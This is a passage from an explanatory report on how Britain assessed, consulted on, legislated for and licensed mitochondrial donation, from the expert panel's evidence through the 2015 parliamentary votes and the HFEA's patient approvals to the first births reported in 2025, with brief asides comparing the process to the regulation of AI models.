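- Ma and colleagues (2016) used PNT to swap mitochondrial DNA between two subspecies that had separated more than 500,000 years ago. In one direction the embryos developed normally, although the males were less fertile. In the other, 359 transferred blastocysts produced one live pup.

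The panel replied that these mice were a poor guide to people. Laboratory strains are inbred, so a harmful combination of genes shows up clearly, whereas people carry more varied genes that can compensate for one another. The subspecies in the last experiment differed at 391 points in their mitochondrial DNA. Two people typically differ at about 45, though a smaller group of pairs differs at around 100. Sharpley's mice had roughly equal amounts of two types of mitochondrial DNA, while mitochondrial donation aims to keep the mother's share below 5%.

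The panel also relied on everyday human experience. Parents from distant populations often have children together, and doctors had not found more mitochondrial disease among those children. Over a few generations, ordinary reproduction replaces almost all the nuclear genes that a line of mitochondria was once paired with. This is a strong argument against a large effect, but a weaker one against a small effect or early miscarriages that nobody records.

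The human laboratory data also supported the panel's position. Kang's team compared pairs of eggs whose mitochondrial DNA differed at 6, 33 or 57 points, and all three groups produced blastocysts at similar rates. Yamada's team found normal energy production in cells with unrelated nuclear and mitochondrial DNA. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, told the trust's news service, BioNews, that there was now "robust evidence" against a mismatch problem. The panel was more careful, calling the risk theoretical and acknowledging that cells in a dish might not represent a whole adult.

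An earlier fertility treatment might have supplied better evidence. Between 1997 and 2001, about 30 babies were born after cytoplasmic transfer, in which doctors injected fluid from a donor's egg, including mitochondria, into the egg of a woman with fertility problems. Appleby (2015) reports in *The ethical challenges of the clinical introduction of mitochondrial replacement techniques* that one of 15 children from an American clinic was diagnosed with a developmental disorder, and that two other pregnancies there had a chromosome abnormality. The US regulator stopped the treatment in 2001. Appleby found no published follow-up of the American children, so Parliament voted without what could have been the most relevant human evidence.

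As a precaution, the panel suggested that clinics consider donors whose mitochondrial DNA belonged to the same broad family, or haplogroup, as the patient's. Matching might not help with reversion, however. In the Newcastle line that reverted, mother and donor belonged to the same haplogroup, while three lines from unmatched pairs stayed stable. The panel also raised the possibility of choosing an unmatched donor whose mitochondrial DNA would multiply faster than the patient's. Nobody knew enough to make that choice reliably, so the panel asked clinics to record the patient's and donor's types so that researchers could compare them with the children's health.

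### Minimum standards for embryologists

Good results from a leading laboratory do not guarantee that another embryologist can repeat them. A clumsy transfer could destroy an embryo or carry over too much of the mother's mitochondrial DNA. The HFEA's staff therefore proposed performance limits that an embryologist had to meet before a clinic could get a licence, and the panel agreed that they were suitable:

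- More than 70% of embryos must survive the procedure.
- The share reaching the blastocyst stage by day five must be at least half the share among untreated control embryos.
- Carryover must average no more than 2%.
- Carryover in any one embryo must not exceed 10%.

A made-up assessment shows why the last limit matters. An embryologist carries out PNT on 20 fertilised eggs, and 16 survive. Eight of those become blastocysts, compared with 12 of 20 controls. Carryover in the eight blastocysts is 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.6% and 11%.

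| Measure | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Above 70% | 16 of 20, or 80% | Pass |
| Blastocyst rate | At least 30%, half the controls' 60% | 8 of 16, or 50% | Pass |
| Average carryover | No more than 2% | 14 ÷ 8 = 1.75% | Pass |
| Highest carryover | No more than 10% | 11% | Fail |

A limit on the average alone would have allowed one embryo in a group of eight to have 16% carryover of the mother's mitochondrial DNA, as long as the other seven had none. A child develops from a single embryo, so the absence of carryover in the other seven would not help a child born from the eighth.

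If the worst embryo had 9% instead of 11%, the embryologist would pass, even though 9% is well above the panel's 5% target. The staff's paper doesn't explain why the 10% limit was higher than the target. Part of the reason may be that the limits were used to test skill on practice embryos, not to decide which embryos a clinic could place in a patient. Even so, 10% was generous, because no blastocyst in the Newcastle study had exceeded 5%.

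The proposed limits also set no minimum number of embryos, which makes a pass hard to interpret. If one transfer in ten produced carryover above 10%, an embryologist who submitted eight embryos would have a 43% chance of having none above that level. The HFEA's staff did recommend that clinics submit their raw data and justify their methods, so assessors could at least see how small the sample was.

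For survival and carryover, the staff cited Newcastle's published results to show that the limits were achievable. This kept the standards realistic, but it tied them more to what one laboratory could do than to the level of carryover at which a child might fall ill. The same difficulty arises in setting thresholds for AI models. The panel described the limits as minimum requirements that would need review as the techniques improved, and the staff assigned that review to the HFEA's scientific advisory committee.

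## Public consultation and the votes in Parliament

The expert panel could estimate the risks of mitochondrial donation, but it had no authority to decide whether Britain should allow a treatment that changes what later generations inherit. Ministers sought approval separately, through an ethics inquiry, a public dialogue, a consultation on draft regulations and a vote in each House of Parliament. In the 2014 consultation, 62% of respondents opposed mitochondrial donation, but nine months later 75% of the MPs who voted approved it.

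### The Nuffield Council's ethics report

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported first, in June 2012. Its working group, with members from science, medicine, philosophy and ethics, spent six months taking evidence from people with a wide range of opinions (*Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders*, 2012). The Council concluded that families could ethically use the techniques if researchers showed them to be acceptably safe and effective and the families had proper information and support. It repeated that position in *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation* (2015).

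The Council's approval was therefore conditional on evidence that did not yet exist. The Council considered only the ethics and left the science to others. The expert panel had already assessed the science, setting ethical questions aside.

The Council also recommended that the law not require a mitochondrial donor to be identifiable to the adult born from her donation, and the government followed this advice in its draft regulations.

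Both sides later used the report in the House of Commons, according to the debate transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2015). Luciana Berger, speaking for Labour, cited the Council's work as a sign of broad public support. Fiona Bruce, a Conservative opponent, pointed out that the Council had called the techniques "a form of germline gene therapy", meaning a treatment that alters inherited DNA.

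### Five ways of asking the public

In January 2012 two secretaries of state asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought of mitochondrial donation. The HFEA hired a consultancy, which used five methods at a total cost of £220,000, according to Participedia, a database of public participation projects.

| Method | Date | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | July 2012 | About 90 people from a broad range of backgrounds, in three cities | Broad support, with conditions |
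| Survey | August 2012 | 979 people, interviewed face to face | Mixed, leaning in favour |
| Online questionnaire | September–December 2012 | 1,836 responses from anyone who wished to reply | More against than in favour |
| Public meetings | November 2012 | 92 people who chose to attend, in London and Manchester | Mixed, leaning in favour |
| Focus group | December 2012 | Six people affected by mitochondrial disease, and a seventh by telephone | Mixed, leaning in favour |

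The workshops were the most in-depth part of the consultation. About 30 people met in each of Newcastle, Cardiff and London, and the same groups came back for a second day. On the first day they learned the biology from posters, a cartoon video, a quiz and a scientist who answered questions. The second day was about ethics, and a bioethicist answered questions instead. Participants discussed what it would mean for a child to have DNA from three people, then changes that pass to later generations, and they voted on the techniques three times that day. They broadly supported letting parents choose, provided parents first heard about the risks and uncertainties.

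Most survey respondents knew little about the subject. Interviewers used demographic quotas to find them in 175 places (Civil Service Quarterly, *Public dialogue*, 2015).

In the questionnaire, by contrast, more people rejected the techniques than accepted them. Cussins and Shanks (2013), in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline*, took the figures from an annex to the HFEA's report. Of the 1,235 people who answered the main question, 349 accepted both techniques, 106 accepted them with reservations and 502 rejected them. Another 503 people sent letters or emails that did not follow the questions, and about 300 of them opposed the techniques.

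Opponents clearly outnumbered supporters, although the HFEA had announced "broad public support". They were not quite the majority that Cussins and Shanks claimed, since the pair's own figures put them at 502 of 1,235, or 41%, and adding the letters and emails raises the share to about 46%.

Much of the gap comes from who took part. People who fill in an online questionnaire usually care about the subject already, and a campaign group can ask its members to respond, so the totals say little about the whole population. The survey and the workshops were better guides to general opinion. They had weaknesses of their own, however:

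- **Order of questions.** The survey started with general questions about science and research before moving to the more ethically difficult ones. Cussins and Shanks thought this encouraged favourable answers.
- **Choice of information.** Organisers dropped a reference to one study from later discussions after it had worried earlier participants, on the grounds that it was only loosely relevant. The HFEA's report acknowledged that some people's trust in the techniques' safety was "relatively fragile, and easily disrupted by new information".
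- **Size.** Ninety people can show how opinions change with knowledge, but they are too few to measure how many people in the country hold each opinion.

An independent evaluation was favourable overall. In *Evaluation of the project*, Watermeyer and Rowe (2013) rated the workshops "highly successful" and the survey useful, though they found the wording and order of its questions imprecise. They also noticed some apathy in the Cardiff workshop, where participants doubted that their views would affect the decision.

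According to the evaluators, the HFEA wanted to learn from the dialogue which ethical issues mattered to people, how they reasoned about them and how informed opinions differed from uninformed ones. Counting supporters was not an aim. The dialogue met its aims fairly well, and it gave the HFEA reason to report that people tended to accept the techniques under certain conditions once they had learned about them. The claim of "broad public support" was less precise, and the HFEA should have reported the questionnaire result alongside it.

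The public's concerns affected the advice given to ministers. According to BioNews, the HFEA recommended that any new regulations cover only mitochondrial replacement, because people feared that allowing it would "open the door to other less desirable" techniques. It also advised limiting treatment to serious disease and, at least at first, licensing it case by case.

### The 2014 consultation

The government then drafted regulations and asked for comments on them from 27 February to 21 May 2014. It received 1,857 responses, according to the ministerial statement in Hansard (2014). Bruce told the Commons that 1,152 of them opposed the techniques.

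Ministers had wanted views on the details, such as what a child could learn about the donor. *Serious mitochondrial disease*, the government's summary of the outcome, reports that four in five respondents argued only for or against the principle. Most of those who commented on the individual proposals were positive. The government kept its plan but made some changes, including special provisions on consent. Jane Ellison, the health minister in the Commons, said these provisions had come out of the consultation.

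Ministers had good reason not to treat the consultation as a referendum. But they had asked about the details while many people still wanted to argue about the principle. Those respondents could reasonably feel that the government had invited their opinion and then ignored it.

Opinion polls also left the public's view unclear. Bruce cited a ComRes poll from the weekend before the Commons vote in which 41% were against the proposals and 21% in favour. In the Lords three weeks later, Lord Deben, a former Conservative minister, also cited a ComRes poll but put opposition at 90%. The two were almost certainly describing answers to different questions. Few people had thought much about mitochondria, so the wording of a question could greatly affect the answer.

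### A vote to accept or reject

In 2008 Parliament had given ministers the power to lift the ban, so the government did not need a new Act. It used regulations under the affirmative procedure, in which both Houses must approve a draft before it becomes law (Law & Religion UK). Members of Parliament can accept or reject the draft but cannot amend it.

Ministers laid the draft regulations before Parliament on 17 December 2014. They noted that the Commons Science and Technology Committee had taken evidence and had urged them to proceed (Parallel Parliament, 2014).

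The Commons debated the regulations on 3 February 2015 for 90 minutes. So many MPs wanted to speak that the Speaker limited backbench speeches to six minutes and then to four. Peter Bone, a Conservative, asked for the motion to come back the following week with more time. Bruce had tabled an alternative motion, but the House could not vote on it. Ellison replied to complaints about haste by pointing to three earlier debates and more than 200 parliamentary questions. The parties gave their members a free vote, and the regulations passed by 382 votes to 128.

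The House of Lords debated them on 24 February for at least three and a half hours. The division there is easy to misread. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, among others, reported that peers had approved the regulations by 280 votes to 48, but the question they voted on was Lord Deben's amendment. As UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) shows, the amendment would have refused approval until a joint committee of both Houses had reported on three subjects:

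1. the safety of the procedures;
2. whether the regulations complied with European Union and domestic law;
3. the key definitions in the regulations.

Forty-eight peers voted for this delay and 280 voted against it. The House then agreed the regulations.

The 48 were therefore not all opponents of mitochondrial donation. Deben began his speech by saying he was in favour of it. Four of the five bishops who took part voted with him, including the Bishop of Carlisle, who had told Ellison three weeks earlier that the Church of England was not opposed in principle. Baroness Warnock, whose committee had laid the foundations of the law in 1984, voted against the delay.

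The all-or-nothing procedure also prevented a separate vote on each technique. This mattered to people who objected only to PNT because it destroys fertilised eggs. Deben said he had no ethical objection to MST and accused ministers of combining the two because a separate vote would have exposed the difference. According to Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 Debate* (2015), Lord Patel, a supporter, replied that nobody yet knew which technique was safer or more effective, and that Parliament should not make a scientific judgement between them. That was a good reason for allowing both, but it did not answer Deben's ethical complaint. The government could have laid two sets of regulations and let members vote on each.

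### The arguments in the two Houses

Supporters relied mainly on the suffering of families. Several MPs spoke of affected families in their constituencies, and Berger cited research that almost 2,500 women of child-bearing age were at risk of passing on the disease. Far fewer would have the treatment. The Labour MP Graham Stringer contrasted the uncertain risk of the technique with a "100% certainty" that the children of affected mothers would suffer. He exaggerated, because some of those children stay healthy, but the comparison was still strong for the women at highest risk.

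Steve Baker, a Conservative MP and engineer who voted against, accepted the strength of that case. But he distinguished between curing someone who is already ill and creating a new person by an untested method. He thought the uncertainty could last for generations and that only experiments on humans could remove it. Frank Dobson, a former Labour health secretary, answered that people had raised the same objections to IVF before the first birth in 1978, and that the parents and doctors had been right to take the risk.

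Nobody disputed that a girl born after mitochondrial donation would pass the donor's mitochondria to her children. Berger saw this as a benefit because the disease would stop with the mother. Bruce and Sir Edward Leigh, another Conservative, objected that it crossed a line that no other country had crossed, and asked where the changes would end. Ellison replied that the 1990 Act, as amended, allowed regulations only for serious mitochondrial disease. Any other technique would need new regulations and another vote. His answer was convincing about what the regulations permitted, but it could not rule out a later Parliament going further. John Hemming, a Liberal Democrat, said he could not see why the same arguments would not justify replacing faulty nuclear DNA.

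The government's working definition of genetic modification covered only changes to nuclear DNA, so it excluded mitochondrial donation. Opponents quoted the statement "PNT involves genetically modifying a human embryo" from an HFEA consultation document. David Burrowes, a Conservative, added that the US Institute of Medicine had used similar language the week before. Ellison said that there was no universally agreed definition and that the HFEA now accepted the government's. Baker called the distinction "semantic sophistry".

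The choice of words had no legal effect, because Parliament had written the 2008 power to cover altered mitochondrial DNA. Ministers also admitted that the change was inherited. But the critics had the better of this argument, because the phrase "genetic modification" frightens people and the government had adopted a definition that let it avoid using it. David Willetts, a former science minister, gave a more substantial defence when he said that the limit worth keeping was on altering a child's character, and that mitochondrial genes did not do that. Bruce objected that mitochondrial disease can cause learning disabilities and dementia, so the genes clearly have some influence on the mind. Liz McInnes, a Labour MP, explained that such effects arise because the brain needs a lot of energy.

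A European Union directive banned gene therapy trials that modify a person's germline, the DNA that passes to descendants. Lord Brennan, a Labour peer and barrister, advised that the regulations probably breached it, and 44 members of the European Parliament made much the same argument in a letter to the health secretary. Ministers replied that the directive covered medicines and that mitochondrial donation was not a medicine. A barrister hired by the Wellcome Trust, which funds the Newcastle research, agreed with them. The government openly described the first use as treatment instead of a trial, so opponents could fairly say that children would be born by a new method without a formal clinical trial.

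### Voting before the experiments were finished

The most serious objection was that researchers would not complete the experiments that the expert panel called critical before Parliament voted. Robert Flello, a Labour MP, asked how the safety review could be finished when the tests were still unpublished. Deben made the same point in the Lords and said that the most important missing experiment was the one on primates. The panel had dropped that experiment from its list in 2013, but other critical experiments were still unfinished. Ellison told MPs that MST had worked in primates but did not mention that there was no similar evidence for PNT.

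The government responded by having Parliament decide whether the treatment could ever be lawful and leaving the HFEA to decide whether it was ready. Ellison said that the panel had endorsed a briefing note explaining that the critical experiments could take place before or after the vote. In the Lords, Lord Elton remarked on the "slight logical discontinuity" of declaring that there was no evidence of risk while asking for so many more tests, and asked whether the HFEA would wait for them. According to Parallel Parliament, the health minister Earl Howe gave an assurance that the experiments "must be done before treatment can take place".

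Willetts thought this arrangement made the vote easier to justify. He said MPs were only allowing the HFEA to consider a treatment, not approving any particular one. Leigh disagreed and called the vote "the final decision", because Parliament would not vote on the principle again.

Each was partly right. The HFEA did wait, and it commissioned a fourth review before it let clinics apply. But the regulations did not name the experiments, so Howe's assurance depended on the HFEA's judgement. They also did not require ministers to return to Parliament if the science changed. Howe had told peers that carryover was very low and unlikely to cause problems. When the stem cell studies found reversion the following year, the HFEA's board decided how to respond, and Parliament, which had voted on the earlier evidence, had no further say.

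A legislature cannot examine every new AI model itself, so it could divide responsibility in the same way. The British example suggests adding a rule that returns the question to elected members when researchers find a risk that was unknown at the time of the vote.

Peers disagreed about whether waiting would do harm. Howe said that it would be "cruel and perverse" to make families wait longer than necessary, according to BioNews' *House of Lords gives green light to mitochondrial donation*. Lord Winston, a fertility doctor and Labour peer, warned that delay would lead to more terminated and lost pregnancies. Deben answered that a joint committee could finish before the HFEA was ready to license anyone, so its work would cause no delay.

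Events partly supported Deben, because the first clinic licence came two years later. But the HFEA started work on its licensing framework only after the Lords vote, according to its *Statement on mitochondrial donation*. Parliament was also about to dissolve for a general election in May, so the committee would probably have had to report to a new Parliament and perhaps a new government. A short inquiry in 2014, while the panel was writing its third report, would have met most of Deben's concerns with few drawbacks.

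### Does the process deserve to be copied?

Supporters were describing the process as a model before the votes. Howe quoted a letter to the *Guardian* from scientists and Nobel Prize winners who called it "exemplary and internationally admired". When the HFEA approved clinical use in December 2016, it said the step-by-step approach had balanced innovation with safety, "maintaining public trust as we go". After the Commons vote, the Bishop of Swindon, Lee Rayfield, argued in Church Times' *Church's position on three-parent embryos is 'nuanced'* (2015) that people with concerns could have confidence in the regulator, because nobody would want to apply for a licence that might lose the technique its public support.

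Critics thought the government and the HFEA were promoting the treatment while claiming to consult on it. Cussins and Shanks wrote that the HFEA's report was meant to "advance" the public's reaction as well as record it. Jessica Cussins and Leah Lowthorp later argued that the process should not be a model for decisions on germline editing, in which scientists would rewrite inherited genes directly. Deben's criticism was milder. He believed most opponents could have accepted a version of the law, and that ministers had stopped looking for agreement once they had the votes.

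The claim about public trust is hard to test because nobody in these debates produced measures of trust from before and after the process, and the 2012 survey and the 2015 polls asked different questions. The best evidence is indirect. The process took years, its consultation results were published, including the unfavourable ones, and a large majority in each House was willing to rely on the HFEA. Dobson told MPs that there had not been "a single scandal" in the regulator's history. A new regulator would not have that reputation, which the HFEA had built over 24 years.

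Cussins and Lowthorp have a strong case on germline editing. Members of Parliament accepted mitochondrial donation largely because it involved only mitochondrial genes and one group of diseases, and ministers could promise that nuclear DNA would stay as it was. Editing could in principle change any gene in the nucleus, for many purposes, so ministers could not give the assurances that persuaded members in 2015. Geoff Watts, who chaired the Nuffield working group, expected the debate over editing to be "far tougher". In BioNews' *Mitochondria in the media* he regretted that his group's report had done so little to start it.

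## Licensing the clinic and approving each patient

The 2015 vote made mitochondrial donation lawful, but a clinic needs two permissions from the HFEA before it can treat anyone. The Licence Committee decides whether the clinic can carry out the technique well, and the Statutory Approvals Committee decides whether a particular woman may have the treatment.

### The decision of 15 December 2016

The HFEA's board first had to agree to accept applications. Staff put two questions to it on 15 December 2016, in a paper that rated the subject a high risk to the organisation. They asked whether research on MST or PNT had advanced far enough for patients to have the treatment, and whether clinics should at first offer it only to the narrow group that the expert panel had recommended. The board said yes to both. The HFEA's chair, Sally Cheshire, said in its announcement that the decision offered hope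 to couples whose children would probably inherit a "life-threatening" form of the disease.

Newcastle's fertility clinic applied for a licence the same day. According to Newcastle University's *Newcastle applies for world's first mitochondrial licence* (2016), the team hoped to treat up to 25 women a year on the National Health Service (NHS) but warned that a shortage of donated eggs could limit treatment.

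### What the clinic had to show

A clinic that already offers IVF applies to add mitochondrial donation to its existing licence. The HFEA requires it to send:

- a CV and references for each embryologist who will do the work, with data showing that he or she meets the limits on embryo survival, development and carryover;
- evidence that the equipment and methods work reliably;
- a list of the quality measures the clinic will track, and how it will report them;
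- the information it will give to patients and donors;
- a plan for following up the children, including an arrangement with a specialist centre for mitochondrial disease.

Only the approved embryologists named on the licence may carry out any part of the procedure. To add another embryologist, the clinic must apply again with that person's results. It must do the work on its own premises, and it may not treat patients with eggs or embryos that have undergone MST or PNT abroad. These conditions prevent a licensed clinic from passing the work to people the HFEA has not assessed.

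Newcastle probably had little difficulty passing the skill assessment, since its own 2016 study had shown that the limits on survival and carryover were achievable. Louise Hyslop, the study's first author, became one of the clinic's licensed PNT practitioners. A clinic new to the technique would find the limits harder to meet.

Newcastle received its licence in March 2017, between 76 and 106 days after applying. In November 2016 the HFEA was taking an average of 50 days to make ordinary licensing decisions, the fastest it had recorded. About three months was still quick for the first licence of its kind, and it helped that the clinic had been preparing its application for some time.

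### What the committee asks about each patient

The regulations require the HFEA to name each woman it approves. The clinic sends her medical and family history, the level of mutated mitochondrial DNA in her body and any relevant research on her mutation. The Statutory Approvals Committee then works through a flow chart, which the HFEA's *SAC decision trees* (2025) sets out for each technique:

1. **Paperwork.** Has the clinic specified MST or PNT, does its licence cover that technique, and will only a named embryologist carry it out?
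2. **Particular risk.** Is there a particular risk that the woman's eggs or embryos will have abnormal mitochondria because of their mitochondrial DNA?
3. **Significant risk of serious disease.** Is there a significant risk that a person with those abnormalities would have or develop serious mitochondrial disease?
4. **Embryo testing.** Would embryo testing be inappropriate for this patient or unlikely to succeed?

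If every answer is yes, the committee approves the treatment, on condition that the egg comes from the woman it has named. If any answer is no, it either refuses, giving its reasons, or adjourns and asks for more information.

The test of particular risk is easy to meet. The HFEA decided in its guidance to the committee that any woman with an identified harmful mutation in her mitochondrial DNA meets it, because nobody can predict how much of the mutated DNA her eggs will contain.

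The question about serious disease takes more judgement. Committee members begin with the worst symptoms the mutation is known to cause, and they should refuse if even those are not serious enough. They also consider the usual age of onset, how the disease affects people's lives and what treatment exists. To judge how likely the disease is, they compare the patient's level of mutated DNA with the level that usually causes symptoms, and with the levels in any relatives who have had affected children. For some rare mutations, however, nobody knows what level causes symptoms. Neither the regulations nor the guidance defines what probability counts as "significant".

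The woman's own doctor has to explain in the application why embryo testing would be unsuitable for her. An independent expert reviews that explanation, and the committee can consult another expert if it is still unsure.

### A smaller group than the law allowed

The regulations contain only the two tests of risk. The HFEA itself added the condition about embryo testing after the panel's fourth review, by changing its code of practice for clinics, its instructions on licence applications, the patient application form and the committee's guidance. It planned to publish the new code in April 2017, two months before the first patient's application arrived.

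In one example from the committee's guidance, a woman's embryo testing succeeds, but some of her other embryos have enough mutated DNA to cause serious disease. She may still meet the legal test of significant risk, because that test concerns a child conceived without mitochondrial donation. But under the added condition she would normally not qualify, since testing has already worked for her.

The condition was carelessly worded. The HFEA's papers sometimes require that embryo testing be inappropriate for the woman "and" likely to fail, and sometimes that it be inappropriate "or" likely to fail. The draft guidance for the committee contained both versions. Read strictly, "and" would exclude a woman for whom testing was medically unsuitable but might have worked. The 2025 flow chart uses "or", which is more sensible.

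Because the condition is only in guidance, the HFEA can widen the group again without a vote, within the limits Parliament set. This flexibility is useful while evidence is still arriving, and a regulator of AI models could likewise start by permitting only a few uses. But the regulator can also relax its guidance under pressure, so it should publish the evidence for any change.

### The first patient

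*IVF*, a written parliamentary answer by a health minister (Kamall, 2021), gives the dates of the first 26 approvals. The HFEA received the first application on 28 June 2017 and filed it as M0001. The patient had a mutation in the mitochondrial gene MT-TK.

In the *Guardian* article *UK doctors select first women to have 'three-person babies'*, Sample (2018) described the committee's minutes for this patient and the next. Both women carried mutations that cause MERRF syndrome, which affects about one person in 100,000. It usually begins in childhood or adolescence with sudden spasms and can lead to weakness, deafness, dementia and early death.

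The committee reviewed the women's medical and family histories and concluded that their children might have a "serious multi-systemic and progressive disease" that would severely affect their quality of life. Embryo testing was unsuitable for both women. The committee approved M0001 on 31 August 2017, 64 days after the application arrived, and the second patient on 26 October.

These decisions only became public on 1 February 2018, so people often date the first approvals to that year. BioNews' *Women selected for mitochondrial donation in UK* reported that the two cases had taken nearly a year to approve. That is roughly the time from the clinic's licence to the announcement, but the committee took about two months over each case.

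The published minutes did not describe the women in detail, because both wanted to remain anonymous. Some of these mutations are so rare that naming one could identify a patient, and Kamall's answer omitted the exact mutation in 14 of the 26 cases. Protecting patients' identities is a good reason for secrecy, but the missing details make it hard for outsiders to check whether the committee applied its criteria consistently.

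### Approvals and waiting times

Later totals come from the HFEA's *Mitochondrial donation treatment*, the Newcastle team's October 2024 briefing recorded in the HFEA's *SCAAC minutes* (2024), and the regulator's statement on the births in 2025.

| Period | New approvals | Running total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2017 | 2 | 2 | Kamall |
| 2018 | 10 | 12 | Kamall |
| 2019 | 5 | 17 | Kamall |
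| 2020 | 5 | 22 | Kamall |
| January–October 2021 | 4 | 26 | Kamall |
| To 10 May 2023 | 6 | 32 | HFEA |
| To October 2024 | 0 | 32 | HFEA |
| To 1 July 2025 | 3 | 35 | HFEA |

The numbers are far below the 25 women a year that Newcastle had hoped to treat. In 2018, the busiest year, the committee approved only ten. All the treatment used PNT. Parliament had also allowed MST, but *IVF*, another ministerial answer (Markham, 2023), shows that no clinic in the country had used it to create an embryo for treatment.

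Seven of the 12 entries in Kamall's list of mutations are for one of two mutations best known for causing Leber hereditary optic neuropathy. People with this disease lose their central vision, often as young adults, but many who carry the mutations never do. Sight loss is serious but seldom life-threatening, so the committee has applied a broader standard than Cheshire's announcement suggested. It was entitled to do so, because the legal standard for severity is only "serious".

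The median time for the first 26 approvals was about 15 weeks after the HFEA received the application. The quickest took 52 days, and seven took more than 200. The HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee, which approves these patients, also decides whether clinics can test embryos for a condition not approved before, and in 2016 those decisions took about 50 days. Approving a patient for mitochondrial donation therefore typically took about twice as long, which matters to women whose fertility is declining.

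The committee was not the main cause of delay, however. A member of the House of Lords pointed out that no more than five patients had been treated by 20 January 2020, although the HFEA had already approved 17. The Department of Health and Social Care replied that the timing of treatment was a matter for doctors. In October 2024 the Newcastle team said it was treating patients in groups to save its supply of the agent that fuses the membranes during PNT.

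### The application that seemed to have failed

In April 2019 a health minister told the Commons that the HFEA had received 15 applications by the end of January and approved 14 (Doyle-Price, 2019, *Embryos*). The peer who asked about delays assumed that the HFEA had refused the remaining application and wanted to know why. The department did not directly address the supposed refusal, but said that the HFEA had considered 17 applications by 25 February 2020 and that all "have now been approved".

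Kamall's dates show that the fifteenth application was M0011, which arrived on 12 July 2018 and was still undecided when the minister's count ended. The committee approved it on 29 August 2019, more than 13 months after it arrived.

M0013 involved the same mutation as M0011, arrived two days later and was approved that October. M0011's delay must therefore have come from something other than the mutation, such as the patient's circumstances or missing information. The committee may have adjourned M0011 to ask for more evidence, but neither the dates nor the ministers' answers show whether it did.

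Some other early cases were also slow. The committee approved M0007 in May 2018, ten weeks after receiving it, while four older applications waited until July or August. A general backlog would probably have delayed M0007 too, so the committee may have had questions specific to those four cases.

The numbering also has an unexplained gap at M0023. The Department of Health and Social Care said that the committee had approved every application it considered up to 31 October 2021, so M0023 was not refused in that period. The clinic may have withdrawn it, or the committee may not have considered it by then. The HFEA's totals for later years count only approvals, so they don't show whether it has refused any applications since.

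### Two explanations for a perfect record

A committee that approves every application may be receiving only good ones, or it may not be checking them very hard.

The Newcastle clinic selects its patients carefully. By October 2024 its advice clinic had seen 189 women, of whom 131 went on to a fertility assessment. Forty-two had treatment with embryo testing, and only 32, about one in six of the women seen, had received approval for PNT. The clinic had not rejected all the others, since it also offers egg donation and some women may have decided against treatment.

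The committee can influence that selection without refusing anyone. Under the code of practice, the clinic should consider the same criteria before it applies. Suppose 100 women ask about treatment and 20 meet the criteria. If the clinic expects the committee to enforce the criteria, it will apply for only those 20, and the committee will approve them all. If the clinic expected no scrutiny, it might apply for 40.

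However, the criteria could allow a weak check. Every woman with an identified harmful mutation meets the criterion for particular risk, and the criterion for serious disease starts from the worst case and has no numerical threshold. The judgement of whether embryo testing would work depends heavily on the opinion of the doctor who wants to treat the patient. Newcastle is also a major national centre for these diseases, so the HFEA may struggle to find an equally experienced reviewer who does not work closely with its team.

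The committee's other decisions suggest that it does not approve every application. At two meetings in autumn 2016 it considered five applications to test embryos for new conditions and adjourned one. It also refused one of two requests for special permissions, which usually concern moving eggs, sperm or embryos across borders. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 12 March 2025* (2025) record that the committee had approved "the majority" of a recent group of embryo-testing applications, along with one for PNT.

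Careful selection by the clinic is therefore the better explanation for the approval rate. But the rate doesn't show how often the committee would catch a mistake, because nobody outside the process knows whether Newcastle has ever submitted an unsuitable case. The HFEA could make this easier to judge by publishing, without patients' details, how often the committee adjourned an application and how often the independent reviewer disagreed with the clinic.

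In 2021 a peer asked the government for its assessment of the small number of approvals, and the department replied that it had made none. A review would be especially useful before the HFEA licensed a second clinic, because less experienced doctors would probably select patients less reliably and the committee would then have to find the errors itself.

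## Births, follow-up and what the results can show

The Newcastle team published its first clinical results in July 2025, eight years after the clinic received its licence. Seven women had given birth to eight children after PNT, and another woman was pregnant. All eight children were healthy at birth, and none has shown signs of mitochondrial disease. But three had measurable levels of their mothers' mutated DNA, and the team could not explain the two highest levels.

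### From referral to birth

McFarland and colleagues report that doctors had referred 196 women to the programme and that its advice clinic had assessed 163 of them. (HFEA minutes from October 2024 describe 189 women as already seen, but that figure probably counts referrals.) Many women came only to learn what their options were. Others had too few eggs left for IVF or were not well enough for a pregnancy.

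Published figures differ on how many women were treated. The HFEA said in its statement on the births that 25 had undergone PNT. The accepted manuscript by McFarland and colleagues also gives 25, counting women who had finished treatment or were "in process", but the abstract of the final version, *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (2025), gives 22. Hyslop and colleagues explain both figures in the companion paper.

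| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| HFEA approved PNT | 32 |
| Clinic collected eggs | 25 |
| Clinic injected the eggs with sperm | 22 |
| Embryologists carried out PNT | 19 |
| Woman had an embryo fit to transfer | 18 |
| Doctors confirmed a pregnancy at seven weeks | 8 |
| Woman gave birth | 7 |

Three of the 25 women still had their eggs in storage. Another three had no normally fertilised eggs, so the embryologists could not attempt PNT. The remaining 19 women had the procedure, a number also reported in Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK*, so the HFEA's figure of 25 was six too high.

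Eight (36%) of the 22 women whose eggs the clinic injected became pregnant, close to the 41% among the 39 women who had embryo testing at the same clinic. But PNT took more attempts. Its 40 single-embryo transfers led to eight pregnancies, a rate of 20%, compared with 39% for embryo testing, in which doctors sometimes transferred two embryos. Fewer of the PNT patients' eggs had fertilised normally, possibly because of freezing or the mutations themselves.

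PNT patients were also more likely to lose a pregnancy very early, between a positive test and the seven-week scan. Edward Morrow had warned that a mismatch between nuclear and mitochondrial DNA might go unnoticed because it caused losses this early. Six women had such a loss, but three of them later had pregnancies that continued past seven weeks, two with eggs from the same donor as before. Those two cases are evidence against a mismatch as the cause, though two women are too few to settle the question.

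The pregnancies were unevenly spread across the diseases. Five of the eight women who became pregnant carried mutations for Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, which causes sight loss. The clinic had no pregnancies among four women with a mutation in MT-TK, the gene affected in the first patient the HFEA approved, or among three with m.3243A>G, the most common mutation in the study.

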